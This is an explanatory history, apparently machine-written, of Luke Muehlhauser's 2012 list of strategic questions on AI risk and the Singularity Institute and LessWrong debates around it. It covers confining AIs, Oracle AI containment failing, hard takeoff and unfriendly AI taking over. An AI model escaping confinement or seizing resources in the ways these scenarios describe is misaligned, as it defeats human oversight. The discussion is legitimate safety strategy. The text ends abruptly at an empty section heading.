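# Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 list of strategic questions about AI risk

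## Where the questions came from, 2000 to March 2012

In April 2012 Luke Muehlhauser was head of the Singularity Institute (SI), a small Californian nonprofit. On 1 April he posted a numbered list of 25 questions on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The questions concern how to predict when advanced AI will arrive, how fast it might improve itself, and what people who worry about it should do.

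Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher with no formal education past high school, founded the Singularity Institute (SI) in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. For years it did little beyond supporting Yudkowsky's research. By the time of its *Strategic Plan* (2011), SI had an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with about 1,000 attendees, and recruited supporters through LessWrong, which had over 100,000 visitors a month. SI changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, so later documents about this period use that name.

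Muehlhauser was a research fellow at SI when its president, Michael Vassar, left in 2011 to help start a personalized-medicine company. Muehlhauser took over as executive director and, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, held the post until 2015. He introduced basic nonprofit practices, such as a donor database and monthly progress reports, and pushed for more papers. *Three new papers on AI risk* counts five peer-reviewed SI publications from 2000 to 2011, four of them by Yudkowsky, and eight for 2012 before the year had ended.

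SI's closest partner was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had directed since its founding in 2005. In March 2012 Muehlhauser described FHI as the only other major institute working largely on existential risk, meaning any risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as under a world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove.

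### The argument behind the questions

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine better than people at every intellectual task could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Daniel Dewey, who had written for SI on how an AI might learn values, summarized the later form of the argument in two paragraphs, which Muehlhauser reprinted in *So You Want to Save the World* (2011).

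The first paragraph is pessimistic. Hardware and software keep improving, and human biology and biases suggest that people are far below the upper limit of intelligence. Most AIs would have economic reasons to make themselves smarter, so an intelligence explosion is very likely. Human values are complex and fragile, and an AI will share few of them unless its builders make a great effort to put them in, so a bad explosion is the default. SI used the term unfriendly AI (uFAI) for a superhuman AI whose goals are not good for humanity. Such an AI need not be malicious. One told to maximize paperclip output might strip the planet for metal. A Friendly AI (FAI) has goals that are good for humanity, and might cure diseases while leaving people to run their own lives.

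Dewey's second paragraph gives reasons why a Friendly AI might be possible. It starts from a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions (for instance, whoever prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C), then there is a utility function whose expected value is higher under one gamble than another exactly when the person prefers the first. Dewey took this to suggest that humans have some most-preferred goal that one could state formally. Yudkowsky had proposed looking for it by having an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. An AI could also keep its goal while rewriting itself, because changing the goal would be a disaster by the standard of the goal it already had. For the same reason, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill.

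The theorem is the weakest step here because it covers only consistent preferences. Muehlhauser's own article acknowledges that humans do not seem to have coherent utility functions, citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how real choices violate the theorem's conditions. At best, the theorem supplies a goal for a version of a person whose preferences have been made consistent, and it does not settle who should make them so.

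People in this small circle also disagreed about the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A "hard" takeoff takes very little time. For example, a system might go from matching a competent programmer to outthinking every laboratory on Earth over a weekend. In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated the question with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and colleagues in a long series of blog posts. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, while Hanson expected something slower and more gradual.

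Their disagreement bears on why SI thought it needed strategy research, meaning work on what to do about AI risk and in what order. Strategy includes deciding whether to publish a theorem about how an AI could keep its goals, but not the technical work of proving it. Muehlhauser gave the rationale in March 2012, when he opened a series of LessWrong posts on the subject. He argued that engineers usually learn by trial and error, but nobody can try several intelligence explosions and pick the best result, so people have to predict how events will unfold and choose beforehand. The options he had in mind included raising public awareness, assembling a Friendly AI team and studying how to confine an AI. His argument is strongest if takeoff is hard. If Hanson was right, weaker systems would come first, and people could make some of their mistakes on those.

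### The open problems of 2011

Muehlhauser opened the series by listing thirteen questions from *So You Want to Save the World* and twelve more from a workshop that SI held after its 2011 Summit.

The article sorts open problems into safe AI architectures, safe AI goals, and strategy. The questions about architectures include how to confine an AI, and whether people should aim for an Oracle AI, which answers questions but does not act in the world. A chemist might ask an Oracle which compound blocks a virus, and people would then decide whether to make the compound it named. The philosopher David Chalmers had already pointed out that no confinement is complete, because a useful AI must have some effect on people, if only through what they observe of it. The questions about goals include how to derive a utility function from inconsistent human wants, and whether to count only the wants of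 humans.

Most of the questions in the strategy part come with a short summary of findings so far. The summary on forecasting is mostly discouraging. Muehlhauser wrote that no method, including expert surveys and prediction markets, had been proven to predict technology over the long term. He saw some hope in the stability of Moore's law and in Béla Nagy's database of performance curves, which track the performance of many technologies over time. Forecasters can use such data to test a rule of extrapolation against past cases, but only for technologies that already exist and whose performance can be measured.

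Muehlhauser cited Carl Shulman, a researcher at SI, on arms races between governments. In 2009 Shulman had given reasons to prefer "cooperative control of the development of software entities" to other ways of lowering the risk. Muehlhauser added that these scenarios needed much more analysis. Elsewhere in the article he described governments as possible funders of safety work, but also as a threat to it, since they might nationalize advanced AI groups, including safety researchers, once general AI drew near.

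Whether to publish research on safe AI architectures was a sharper dilemma. Most such research would help people build both friendly and unfriendly AI, and would make unfriendly AI in particular easier to build. But Muehlhauser argued that without it, only unfriendly AI is possible. The article leaves this unresolved, along with the question of whether researchers would get further in ten years by starting at once, or by spending seven of those years raising funds and improving people's reasoning and then hiring more and better researchers.

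Many of these questions draw on differential technological development, an idea Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, as when a government pays for vaccines before anyone can cheaply engineer a virus. The hard case in the article is whole brain emulation (WBE), a computer simulation of a particular person's brain (an "upload") that is detailed enough to think as that person does. FHI held an expert workshop on the subject in May 2007. The summary on the Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* page describes emulation as a formidable engineering problem with a well-defined goal. The next year, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*.

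Uploads might solve the problems of Friendly AI, since they would be human minds with more time to think. But research toward them might first produce neuromorphic AI, which uses the brain's design without copying any particular person. A modest example would be a program that reuses the wiring of the visual cortex but has no one's memories. A more general neuromorphic AI could be as capable as an upload, but the reasons for trusting an upload would not apply to it.

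### The workshop after the 2011 Summit

People around SI had at first leaned toward emulation. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Anna Salamon (2011), who worked at SI, cited an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Summit. The vast majority thought emulation was the safer route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full breadth of human ability. Salamon gave three reasons it could be safer. Psychologists already know a good deal about humans, so planners could choose whom to emulate and design institutions with the right incentives. Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would help them monitor later, less humanlike systems. They would also provide a great deal of thought per unit of computing power, so designers could rely on deep theory instead of brute force. But in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a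 talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon described emulation as only a possible help in building safe AI, not a stable resting point.

Participants in the two-day workshop after the 2011 Summit discussed the more practical question of whether anyone should try to speed up emulation. The organizers ran it as an expert elicitation, collecting participants' probability estimates and weighing the considerations on each side. Salamon and Muehlhauser wrote the report, which SI published in February 2012. Participants gave a roughly 14% chance of a "win", a good outcome for humanity, if AI built from scratch, whether Friendly or not, came first.

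The group opposed accelerating emulation, even though that number alone might seem to favor it. The considerations were so close that the participants used timelines as a tiebreaker. Pushing emulation technology would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, and a win seemed less likely with less time to prepare.

A simple calculation shows why timelines could matter so much. Let *w* be the chance of a win if emulation comes first. A push that moves ten percentage points of probability from AI built from scratch to emulation adds 0.10 × (*w* − 0.14) to the overall chance of a win. Even if *w* were one half, the gain would be under four percentage points. Losing a little preparation time across all scenarios could cancel that gain, and so could a push that mostly yielded neuromorphic AI. The 2011 advice is therefore consistent with the 2009 poll, because a person can think emulation is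 the safer route and still not want to hurry it.

By the report's own account, the elicitation had many design shortcomings, and its advice is a best guess given the considerations so far. The 14% deserves the same caution, because the people giving it had come to a workshop run by an institute devoted to AI risk, and nobody had a record of correct forecasts on such a question. FHI's polling had similar limits. For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked people at an Oxford conference for the years by which they thought human-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. They got 35 forms back, a response rate of about 41%.

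Readers on LessWrong raised further objections. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had worked on decision theory there, thought the odds were much lower than 14% and wondered whether participants had counted partial wins. Another reader doubted that neuromorphic AI would arrive before emulation, because knowing how neurons work is far from knowing how to build a mind out of them. The reply was that evolution has already shaped neurons for intelligence, that the brain is a working example to copy, and that its simpler parts will probably run on computers before the whole brain does.

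Wei Dai also saw that the tiebreaker has a further implication beyond those in the report: if earlier superintelligence is worse, nobody should accelerate AI built from scratch either. Muehlhauser agreed and replied that SI had already recommended this in print. Wei Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI. Another commenter objected that a few people falling silent would barely slow the field, and that giving up on the theory of Friendly AI meant certain defeat.

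This reflected a disagreement about what emulation would change. Wei Dai argued that Friendly AI is much harder to build than AGI, so its builders would need a large lead in people and computing power before emulation, but that a small lead might be enough to win a race to control emulation. The winners would then have no strong reason to rush and could think for thousands of subjective years. The commenter answered that one project was unlikely to beat every rival to control of emulation, and that rival AGI projects would also get the extra thinking time. The answer depends on how hard each kind of AI is to build, which neither claimed to know.

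Suspicion of emulation research has lasted. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the research is dangerous, though it treats a finished emulation as more or less aligned with human values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is more dismissive and argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work.

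### Strategy work out of public view

One of the workshop's twelve questions was how much strategy is worth compared with direct technical progress. Wei Dai replied that people undervalued strategy, and asked why LessWrong had so little discussion of it and so much of decision theory and Oracle AI. One possible reason was that most posts there followed up on something Yudkowsky had written, and he had never written a post on strategy.

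Muehlhauser answered that a lot of strategy work was going on but almost none of it was public. Researchers at SI, FHI and elsewhere had spent many thousands of hours discussing it. SI had held a series of ten-hour strategy meetings in January, and Shulman had just spent two weeks in Oxford working on strategy with FHI almost every day. He said that much of the thinking from the past five years would appear in a book Bostrom was writing.

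Only parts of this can be checked. MIRI's *Progress Report, February 2012* (2012) confirms that Shulman spent two weeks at FHI but doesn't describe what was discussed there. "Almost none" fits the publication record fairly well. The exceptions before 2012 on MIRI's list of papers include a 2009 conference paper on arms control by Shulman and Stuart Armstrong, and a few papers from 2010 on brain emulation and the economics of software minds. An outsider who read those still couldn't tell what the private conversations had settled. In the same discussion, a reader who had enjoyed the workshop's questions asked SI to organize them, say which mattered most, and let the LessWrong community help answer them.

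## The 25 questions of April 2012 and the first replies

Muehlhauser partly met that request with his list of 1 April, *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He gave each question a permanent number so that readers could refer to it, but the list is "in no particular order". He asked readers to pick the three to five questions on which LessWrong could most easily make progress, but did not say which questions mattered most.

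Most of the questions had appeared before. Muehlhauser's introduction to the series, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, already contained the first 22 in some form. He credited 1 to 13 to his 2011 article and 14 to 22 to the workshop. Wei Dai proposed 24 and 25 in a comment on the introduction. Only question 23, on dangers that arise from computation itself, was new. These credits show where Muehlhauser found the questions, but some may have originated elsewhere. One commenter joked that question 12 "sounds like something I wrote", and a nearly identical question appears in a LessWrong thread called *Questions for a Friendly AI FAQ*.

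Muehlhauser dropped three of the workshop's questions without giving a reason: whether Friendly AI research is possible on a seastead (a floating settlement outside any country's territory), whether environmentalists could become concerned about existential risk, and whether there is such a thing as bad publicity. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, had answered all three in a comment on the introduction. He wrote that if governments cared enough about AI for a laboratory's location to matter, people would already be taking the subject seriously, and a small seasteading group would be unlikely to build the AI. He thought environmentalists would be easier to interest in extreme global warming than in AI, and he counted anything that made the field look like "an area for cranks" as bad publicity.

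None of the questions is about when AI will arrive. Question 1 covers only how one could predict such things, although the workshop had used timelines to decide its advice on brain emulation. Muehlhauser's list also takes the danger from AI as given. A LessWrong post from the same spring, *against "AI risk"*, called it strange to assume that both the risks and the opportunities must come from AI "before the analysis even begins". Wei Dai had suggested calling the subject "Singularity strategies" instead. The objection is partly fair, because the list covers uploads but has no question about making people more intelligent by other means, which Wei Dai had counted among three possible approaches when discussing the workshop's report.

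### Forecasting and takeoff

Question 1 is how to predict technological development. Muehlhauser's notes suggest checking whether technology futures have a good record, and whether accurate past forecasters shared traits or circumstances. A commenter proposed collecting expert opinion, partly because experts who answer such questions may start to care about them.

Question 12 is how to build microeconomic models of uploads and self-improving systems. A simple model might treat uploads as workers whom an employer can copy for the price of a computer, and calculate the effect on wages. *So You Want to Save the World* credits Hanson with the preliminary steps and suggests such models might help predict how fast takeoff will be and whether one system or many will hold power afterward.

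Question 20 is how hard takeoff will be. Muehlhauser added two narrower questions to the workshop's version. One is whether intelligence depends more on algorithms or on content, such as accumulated knowledge and skills. An AI that mostly needs a better algorithm could improve greatly in one step, but one that needs content may have to gather it piece by piece. The other is how far takeoff depends on slow experiments in the physical world. Even an AI that thinks very fast has to wait for a factory to make any new kind of chip it needs.

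One reader argued that even a brilliant mind running on a supercomputer would not forecast the weather much better than the best existing programs, because tiny errors in the starting data grow exponentially. This limits what a superhuman AI could predict, but an AI does not need to forecast the weather to improve its own code. Armstrong thought there was little useful data on takeoff and recommended planning for several scenarios instead of estimating probabilities. The workshop, by contrast, had asked its participants for numerical estimates.

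How much warning people will get depends on these answers.

### Which technology to push or hold back

Question 2 is which technologies to speed up or slow down, and in particular whether to push brain emulation. Two narrower questions bear on it: how strongly neuroscience contributes to AI as opposed to emulation (question 15), and whether uploads can be done safely without turning into neuromorphic AI (question 16).

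Armstrong disagreed with the workshop and recommended pushing emulation. He wanted brain scanning to come first, with an emphasis on fully uploading actual people, and wanted uploads to stay as human as possible in their surroundings, relationships and identities. He also preferred military development of AI to commercial or academic development, but gave no reasons.

The first commenter on the list, probably Wei Dai judging by the wording of a later post, suggested that the operators could confine an upload, forbid it to alter its own brain, and run its simulated neurons no faster than biological ones. If the result was neuromorphic but not superintelligent, they could switch it off, improve the technology and try again. These precautions would help a careful team that already had an upload, but they would not stop another laboratory from using the neuroscience published along the way to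 build neuromorphic AI, which is the danger behind question 15.

In question 22, Muehlhauser asks what kinds of Oracle AI there are, and whether any is both safe and feasible. In March, Armstrong and Wei Dai had argued in the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity* about whether oracles would help at all. Armstrong doubted that anyone could build a Friendly AI in time, and saw oracles as one of several alternatives worth exploring. Researchers might use an oracle to help design a Friendly AI, or the oracle's existence might make people take AI seriously.

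Wei Dai replied that an oracle is a much shorter step from an unfriendly AI than from a Friendly one, because the builders of a Friendly AI still have to solve ethics. Armstrong explained that he only wanted projects that would otherwise build an unfriendly AI to build an oracle instead. Wei Dai asked what good that would do if unfriendly AIs followed immediately. He argued that once the knowledge spread, somebody would fail to contain an oracle or would deliberately turn one into an AI that acted on its own initiative.

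Armstrong answered that oracles would give people a period in which they knew superintelligence was possible and were still alive to act on it. They could run experiments during that period, whereas the builders of a Friendly AI have to get the theory right without testing it. Wei Dai conceded that the knowledge might spread more slowly than he had assumed, especially from a military project, but added that armies and their contractors seemed no better at network security than anyone else. He asked how long the period would last.

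Armstrong gave no figure. He said that oracles would help most in a medium-speed takeoff, because a fast one would leave no time for experiments and in a slow one people would have moved beyond oracles before AI became dangerous. The case for oracles therefore depends on question 20. Vladimir Nesov, another regular commenter, raised the further concern that safety guidelines for oracles might persuade AI researchers that the problem was solved, and make it harder to argue against building general AI in the first place. Armstrong answered that, in his experience, getting those researchers to admit there might be a safety problem was "over 90% of the battle".

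### How hard Friendly AI is, and who should build it

Question 14 is how hard it is to create Friendly AI. The first commenter on the list thought it so hard that only someone smarter than human, or with a great deal of subjective time, as a fast upload would have, should try. Armstrong also expected it to be extraordinarily hard, and wanted more work on partial solutions such as oracles and AIs designed to have only a limited effect on the world.

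Someone replying to the first commenter repeated the objection that a Friendly AI project was unlikely to win control of emulation. They added that a catastrophe might come first, so they saw no reason to expect better odds from waiting. People have sometimes built impressive theories within a few decades, so not seeing how to solve a problem today is only weak evidence that nobody will solve it in time. The difficulty might be clearer in fifty years, but it would probably be too late to start.

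Nesov had made a similar argument in the earlier discussion and put rough numbers on it. He recalled giving a 95% chance that nobody would ever solve Friendly AI if people researched it before emulation arrived, and 97% if they did not. Such research would therefore raise the chance of eventual success from 3% to 5%. Nesov accepted Wei Dai's point that it might also raise the risk of unfriendly AI within any given number of years, but thought the eventual outcome mattered more. The two estimates differ by much less than the uncertainty in either, so a slight change to either could reverse the conclusion.

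Question 11 is which problems people must solve themselves and which they can leave to an AI. In the 2011 article, Muehlhauser wondered whether an AI could do the philosophy behind Friendly AI before it took over the world. If so, question 14 would become easier, because the builders would need only a method for finding good goals. But they would have to trust the AI's philosophy, and they may not be able to judge it without doing much of the philosophy first.

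Question 13 is how to be sure that a Friendly AI team will be altruistic. In March a reader had asked whether anyone could trust a few people at SI with the power to shape the universe. "Hell no," Muehlhauser replied, and pointed to this question as an open problem. Armstrong offered three possibilities: build the AI themselves, make altruism normal in the field, or make altruism serve the builders' own interests.

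The first commenter wanted to add a question about whether the team would be sane. Wei Dai developed the point later in 2012 in the post *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane*. Even a team set up only to study whether Friendly AI is feasible might become overconfident, or keep going because it had already spent years on the theory. Its members might grow attached to their status as Friendly AI researchers. If the team decided to give up, some members might leave and start their own projects, taking dangerous knowledge with them.

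Readers suggested having separate people do the feasibility study, or employing testers to look for faults, as one team writing software for NASA does. Another reader pointed to cryptography, where dozens of teams submit competing designs and attack one another's, but doubted that a Friendly AI organization would have enough people or money to do the same. Wei Dai concluded that every reasonable safeguard would at least double the resources needed and slow a careful team relative to a careless one. In 2013 Muehlhauser replied that MIRI was still years away from recruiting such a team, and hoped the matter would become clearer with time.

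Security has a similar drawback. Question 17 asks how much a Friendly AI team must spend on it, and Armstrong's whole answer was "We'll see at the time". A team that guards its work too loosely may let a nearly finished design reach someone less careful, but guarding it too closely shuts out outside criticism. A commenter on the list wondered how far secrecy was already reducing cooperation and trust.

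Question 19 is how difficult it would be to stabilize the world so that people could work on Friendly AI slowly. Armstrong answered "Very". One reader called it virtually impossible, because thousands of people work on AI and not even governments can stop technological progress. But the reader thought someone might slow the field by discouraging funding for AI or making the work unpopular, and that a few extra years could be worth a lot if Friendly AI is hard.

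### What to do with money, people and influence

Questions 7 and 9 are about which interventions to prioritize and how philanthropists can reduce existential risk the most for their money. They are hard to answer separately from the questions about technology, because the best use of a donation depends on those answers.

Take a donor who is considering whether to fund brain emulation. Let *a* be the chance of a good outcome if AI built from scratch comes first, *e* the chance if emulation does, and *n* the chance if neuromorphic AI does. Suppose the donation makes AI built from scratch slightly less likely to come first. A share *s* of the probability it loses goes to emulation, and the rest to neuromorphic AI. If *e* is larger than *n*, the donation helps when

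*s* × *e* + (1 − *s*) × *n* > *a*, or equivalently *s* > (*a* − *n*) / (*e* − *n*).

The workshop's participants put *a* at about 0.14. With invented values of 0.5 for *e* and 0.05 for *n*, the donation helps if more than 20% of the shifted probability reaches emulation. If Friendly AI is easier than the participants thought (question 14), or takeoff is slow enough for people to correct their mistakes (question 20), *a* could be 0.4, which would raise the required share to 78% with the other values unchanged. A donor who believes the lower figure has some reason to fund brain scanning, while one who believes the higher figure should probably fund Friendly AI theory or experiments with oracles. Questions 15 and 16 concern *s* itself. The calculation leaves out lost preparation time, so a full answer also needs the forecasts that question 1 is meant to make possible.

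Armstrong advised donors to fund SI, FHI (where he worked) and similar groups, put them in contact with policymakers, and make existential risk a more respectable subject. He thought attempts to stop dangerous AI projects were unlikely to succeed, and that offering to help a company make its AI safer, while giving it useful advice, might work better.

Question 8 is how people concerned about AI should deal with governments and corporations. Muehlhauser asked whether Eric Drexler's dealings with the US government over molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building things molecule by molecule, held any lessons. Armstrong replied that "beggars can't be choosers" and that, for the moment, researchers should persuade anyone who would listen and give away whatever they knew that improved safety.

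Question 4 is how to reduce the risk of an arms race. Armstrong suggested that AI companies own shares in one another, so that each would lose less if a rival won the race. He also proposed investment funds that require companies to disclose their AI work, and rewards for publishing interim results. These ideas suit companies better than governments, and his only suggestion for governments was to use whatever reduces traditional arms races.

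Questions 6 and 18 are about attracting funding and researchers, and recruiting talent. One reader considered question 6 "by far" the most important on the list. To attract AI researchers, Armstrong recommended conferences, publications and more respectable publicity.

In question 5, Muehlhauser asked how to raise the "sanity waterline", SI's phrase for how well the general public reasons, and how much that would help. One reader called this a noble waste of time and wanted to focus on people who might build an unfriendly AI by accident, such as academics in machine learning. Another replied that AI was more than forty years away, so the next generation would build it and nobody could yet know whom to target. Armstrong thought that improving the reasoning of institutions was more important, and harder.

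This question also drew the most awkward objection to the list. A commenter asked how SI, if it did not know how much better reasoning would help, had decided that Yudkowsky should spend years writing essays on rationality and that it should now create a separate organization to teach it. The same objection could be made to the Friendly AI team. *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, from SI's series on how to buy reductions in AI risk, calls hosting such a team a key part of SI's strategy but grants that this might not be the right path. It argues that building toward a team would make SI a stronger organization and attract capable people even if SI later chose another plan. This is reasonable under uncertainty as long as the plan stays easy to change, but Wei Dai's worry about researchers becoming attached to their project is a reason to doubt that it would.

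Question 10 is how AI compares with other existential risks. In the 2011 article, Muehlhauser cited Yudkowsky's point that AI could destroy humanity or, if done right, protect it from every other existential risk. Much therefore depends on whether AI arrives before, for example, a synthetic biology catastrophe.

Armstrong reported in March that his colleagues at FHI worried less about AI than he did. They ranked it among the top risks, alongside nuclear war, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, pandemics and social collapse, but did not think it was much larger than the others. They had split the danger into steps, such as whether AI is possible this century, whether it would then improve itself explosively, and whether that would end in disaster. They gave the steps probabilities between 20% and 80%, and Armstrong thought the product was somewhere between 10% and 20%. He was working from memory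 and could not find the figures. Three steps at 50% each would give 12.5%, which is within that range, but three at 20% would give under 1% and three at 80% would give 51%, so the result depends heavily on numbers he did not report. Armstrong also suspected that he worried more than his colleagues partly because he had come to FHI through an interest in AI, so he lowered his own estimate somewhat.

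### How to do strategy safely and well

In question 3, Muehlhauser asks which open problems are safe to discuss. His examples include decision theory, government intervention and acausal trade, in which two agents that cannot communicate each act for the other's benefit because each can predict how the other reasons. The danger is what Bostrom calls an information hazard, a risk from spreading true information.

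Armstrong saw little advantage in restricting most topics, given how much was already in print. A commenter on the list went further and called all the problems unsafe *not* to discuss, because researchers without independent review were more likely to cause a disaster by overlooking something than by leaking something. Wei Dai was more worried, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a problem is safe and hard to stop once research has momentum, as Wei Dai had found with decision theory. The problems are also connected, since someone working on human values soon has to ask what a preference is, which leads back to decision theory.

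Nesov proposed working publicly at first and in secret later, because the theory was still too weak to be dangerous and a secret project would probably never start without public work to attract people. Wei Dai replied that public encouragement would have to end well before the secret project began, because interest would keep spreading. Another reader pointed out that question 3 applies to itself, since a published list of forbidden topics would draw attention to them.

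Question 23 asks how much to worry about "metacomputational hazards", which Leo and Pablo (2020) define in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki as risks arising from great computational power. One example involves nonperson predicates, tests that would identify computations that are certainly not people. Without such a test, an AI that simulated someone in great detail might create a conscious being and then delete it. Another example is an oracle whose predictions come true because people act on them, such as a forecast of a bank run that causes one. Muehlhauser also listed "acausal hijacking", in which an AI might change its behavior because of what it infers about a distant mind it can never contact. The only commenter who answered the question thought it was far too early to worry.

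The remaining questions are about strategy research itself. On question 21, about the value of strategy, Armstrong thought the field needed both strategy and technical work, and possibly more strategy than it had. In question 24, Wei Dai asked how to improve how people answer strategy questions. One idea was to separate those who come up with strategic insights from those who keep track of the whole picture, so that nobody choosing a strategy would give too much weight to their own discoveries. Another was to find a better way to combine several people's probability estimates, which could have helped the workshop. Question 25 asks how people in other fields answer strategy questions. The first commenter thought it might be an easy question that LessWrong had overlooked only because its readers did not know those fields.

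Muehlhauser had asked readers to pick out the easiest questions, but few did. The first commenter wanted to begin with 14, 16 and 25. Another nominated 5, 7, 9, 18 and 24, and a third chose 3, 11, 22 and 23. Between them they named twelve questions, with no overlap. The commenter who nominated five questions suggested a poll, and regretted that Muehlhauser had not posted each question as a separate comment for readers to vote on.

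## Attempts to answer them, 2012 to 2015

Muehlhauser's own attempt began with a probability tree, a diagram in which each branch is a possible event with a probability attached. The first five branches in his tree are the events that could happen first. He gave Friendly AI a probability of 0.01, unfriendly AI 0.52, brain emulation 0.07, some other catastrophe 0.35, and anything else 0.05. He chose these numbers only to illustrate the method.

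He described how someone might extend the tree in both directions and then vary the inputs to find out which mattered most. In one example, a private group that cares about safety spends at least $30 billion on brain emulation within 30 years. It might reach emulation before any government, upload some Friendly AI researchers, and have them solve the problem before anyone builds an unfriendly AI.

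The value of such a push depends on how often emulation turns out well, and the tree has no figure for that. Muehlhauser did not assume this, but suppose that Friendly AI always ends well, that a fraction *q* of the futures in which emulation comes first also do, and that all other futures count as zero. The chance of a good outcome is then 0.01 + 0.07*q*, which is 0.0135 if *q* is 0.05 and 0.045 if *q* is 0.5. Doubling the chance that Friendly AI comes first, at the expense of unfriendly AI, would add 0.01. Doubling the chance for emulation in the same way would add 0.07*q*, which is more only if *q* is above one in seven, and nobody knew whether it was.

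Readers made the same complaint in general terms. One wrote that the post explained decision trees but gave no advice on how to assign the probabilities. Another objected to the categories, because an unfriendly AI from a failed Friendly AI project might be nothing like one from an ordinary laboratory. Muehlhauser worried that "so many made-up probabilities" might not help much, and considered a full version too large a project.

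### Whether strategy could produce advice

Later in 2012, Wei Dai asked why SI and LessWrong had not produced any good strategists. Dai had heard that nobody had managed to organize SI's strategy writings for publication, and that the work kept repeating itself without progress.

Muehlhauser agreed that strategy was "bogged down", but blamed a shortage of people, time and money. Salamon was busy launching the Center for Applied Rationality, a new organization to teach people to reason better, and Shulman was on unpaid leave. Muehlhauser had stopped his own series because too much basic material had to be written up first. He expected Bostrom's book in mid or late 2013, and thought SI could finish a wiki on AI risk within two years, though he wasn't confident.

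Wei Dai doubted that either would lead to usable recommendations so soon. The considerations differ so much in kind that people could only weigh them by intuition, which is especially unreliable on this subject. For example, there is a limit to how confident a small team working in secret and in a hurry can be that its Friendly AI design is correct. That limit matters a great deal to whether anyone should form such a team, but Wei Dai knew of no way to work it out and thought this problem alone could take several years.

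Muehlhauser answered that the recommendations would be provisional. Many would be for projects that looked promising and would also provide information, such as how hard Friendly AI is or whether a nonprofit could host a team to build it. This is a sensible way to act without knowing a number like *q*. But it only works if people decide beforehand what result would make them change course, and he didn't say what that would be.

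They also disagreed about recruiting. Wei Dai thought SI should give higher priority to finding "hero strategists", and complained that *So You Want to Save the World* called for mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers but not for strategists. Muehlhauser said that he had meant strategists when he wrote "philosophers". He advertised for mathematicians because they could quickly show whether they were useful by commenting on a written problem. He said a would-be strategist had to read 500 pages and talk with SI or FHI for months before anyone could tell, and that an appeal for strategists would attract many people who had thought about the subject for a month. This argument is about the difficulty of evaluating recruits, and doesn't settle question 21, whether strategy is worth more than mathematics.

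Money was also short. In a June 2012 post on strategic research, Muehlhauser described three studies that SI could not yet fund, taken almost directly from questions 2, 3 and 12. By November he had a list of 26 articles he wanted somebody to write. The June post is the clearest case of the questions leading to research proposals, but Muehlhauser wrote both the questions and the proposals.

### Returns on intelligence

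Muehlhauser asked for economic models of self-improving systems (question 12) and asked how abrupt takeoff would be (question 20). In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated both as a problem about returns on investment. When an AI works on improving its own hardware or algorithms, the problem is how much ability it gains and whether that gain is enough to sustain another round of improvement.

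Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's point was that a process that feeds on itself can be slow or very fast depending on details that someone has to understand in advance. He did not claim that AI resembles uranium.

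Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI. If *k* is below one, self-improvement fizzles out. This would happen if results grew only as the logarithm of the effort, as they do in many search problems. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work would return 6.908 units of improvement, and reinvesting those would raise the return only to 6.915. If *k* is slightly above one, AI speeds up growth gradually, as part of a world economy in which no single system matters much. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. If *k* is well above one and the returns come quickly, there is a hard takeoff, in which the AI rewrites its software or gets hold of more computers rather than waiting for someone to build a chip factory.

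Yudkowsky expected the third. He argued that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence does not seem to become exponentially harder to improve. He also argued that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger or faster brains, as an AI could. In a footnote, he called the evolutionary part "incredibly oversimplified". That part rests on a single lineage, which is a biased sample because it produced the creatures asking the question. Improvements that were easy for natural selection may also be hard for engineers.

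He therefore proposed that researchers turn each person's view into growth curves, state which historical facts rule out which curves, and only then combine the views into a forecast. He expected at best a handful of crude yes-or-no answers. He did not expect to learn when AI would arrive, writing, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" His own median estimate was 45 years earlier than Shulman's, and the two were still trying to find out why. He had more hope of learning how fast AI would improve near the human level, because that speed would determine whether the world had time to react.

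MIRI's *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013) describes the 93-page report as an explanation of an open problem, which remained unsolved. MIRI wanted researchers with a background in mathematical economics to work on it, and set up a private mailing list for them.

Despite the similar wording, there is little reason to think that question 12 prompted the report. The argument was well under way before the list, with a debate on takeoff in 2008 and a second debate, held in person, in 2011. Hanson and colleagues reprinted the report beside the first debate and a transcript of the second. Yudkowsky was responding to Anders Sandberg's observation in 2010 that there were almost no models of an intelligence explosion. On the part of question 12 about uploads, Hanson had already published equations in 1998 for an economy in which employers can turn computers into skilled workers.

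### A model of an AI race

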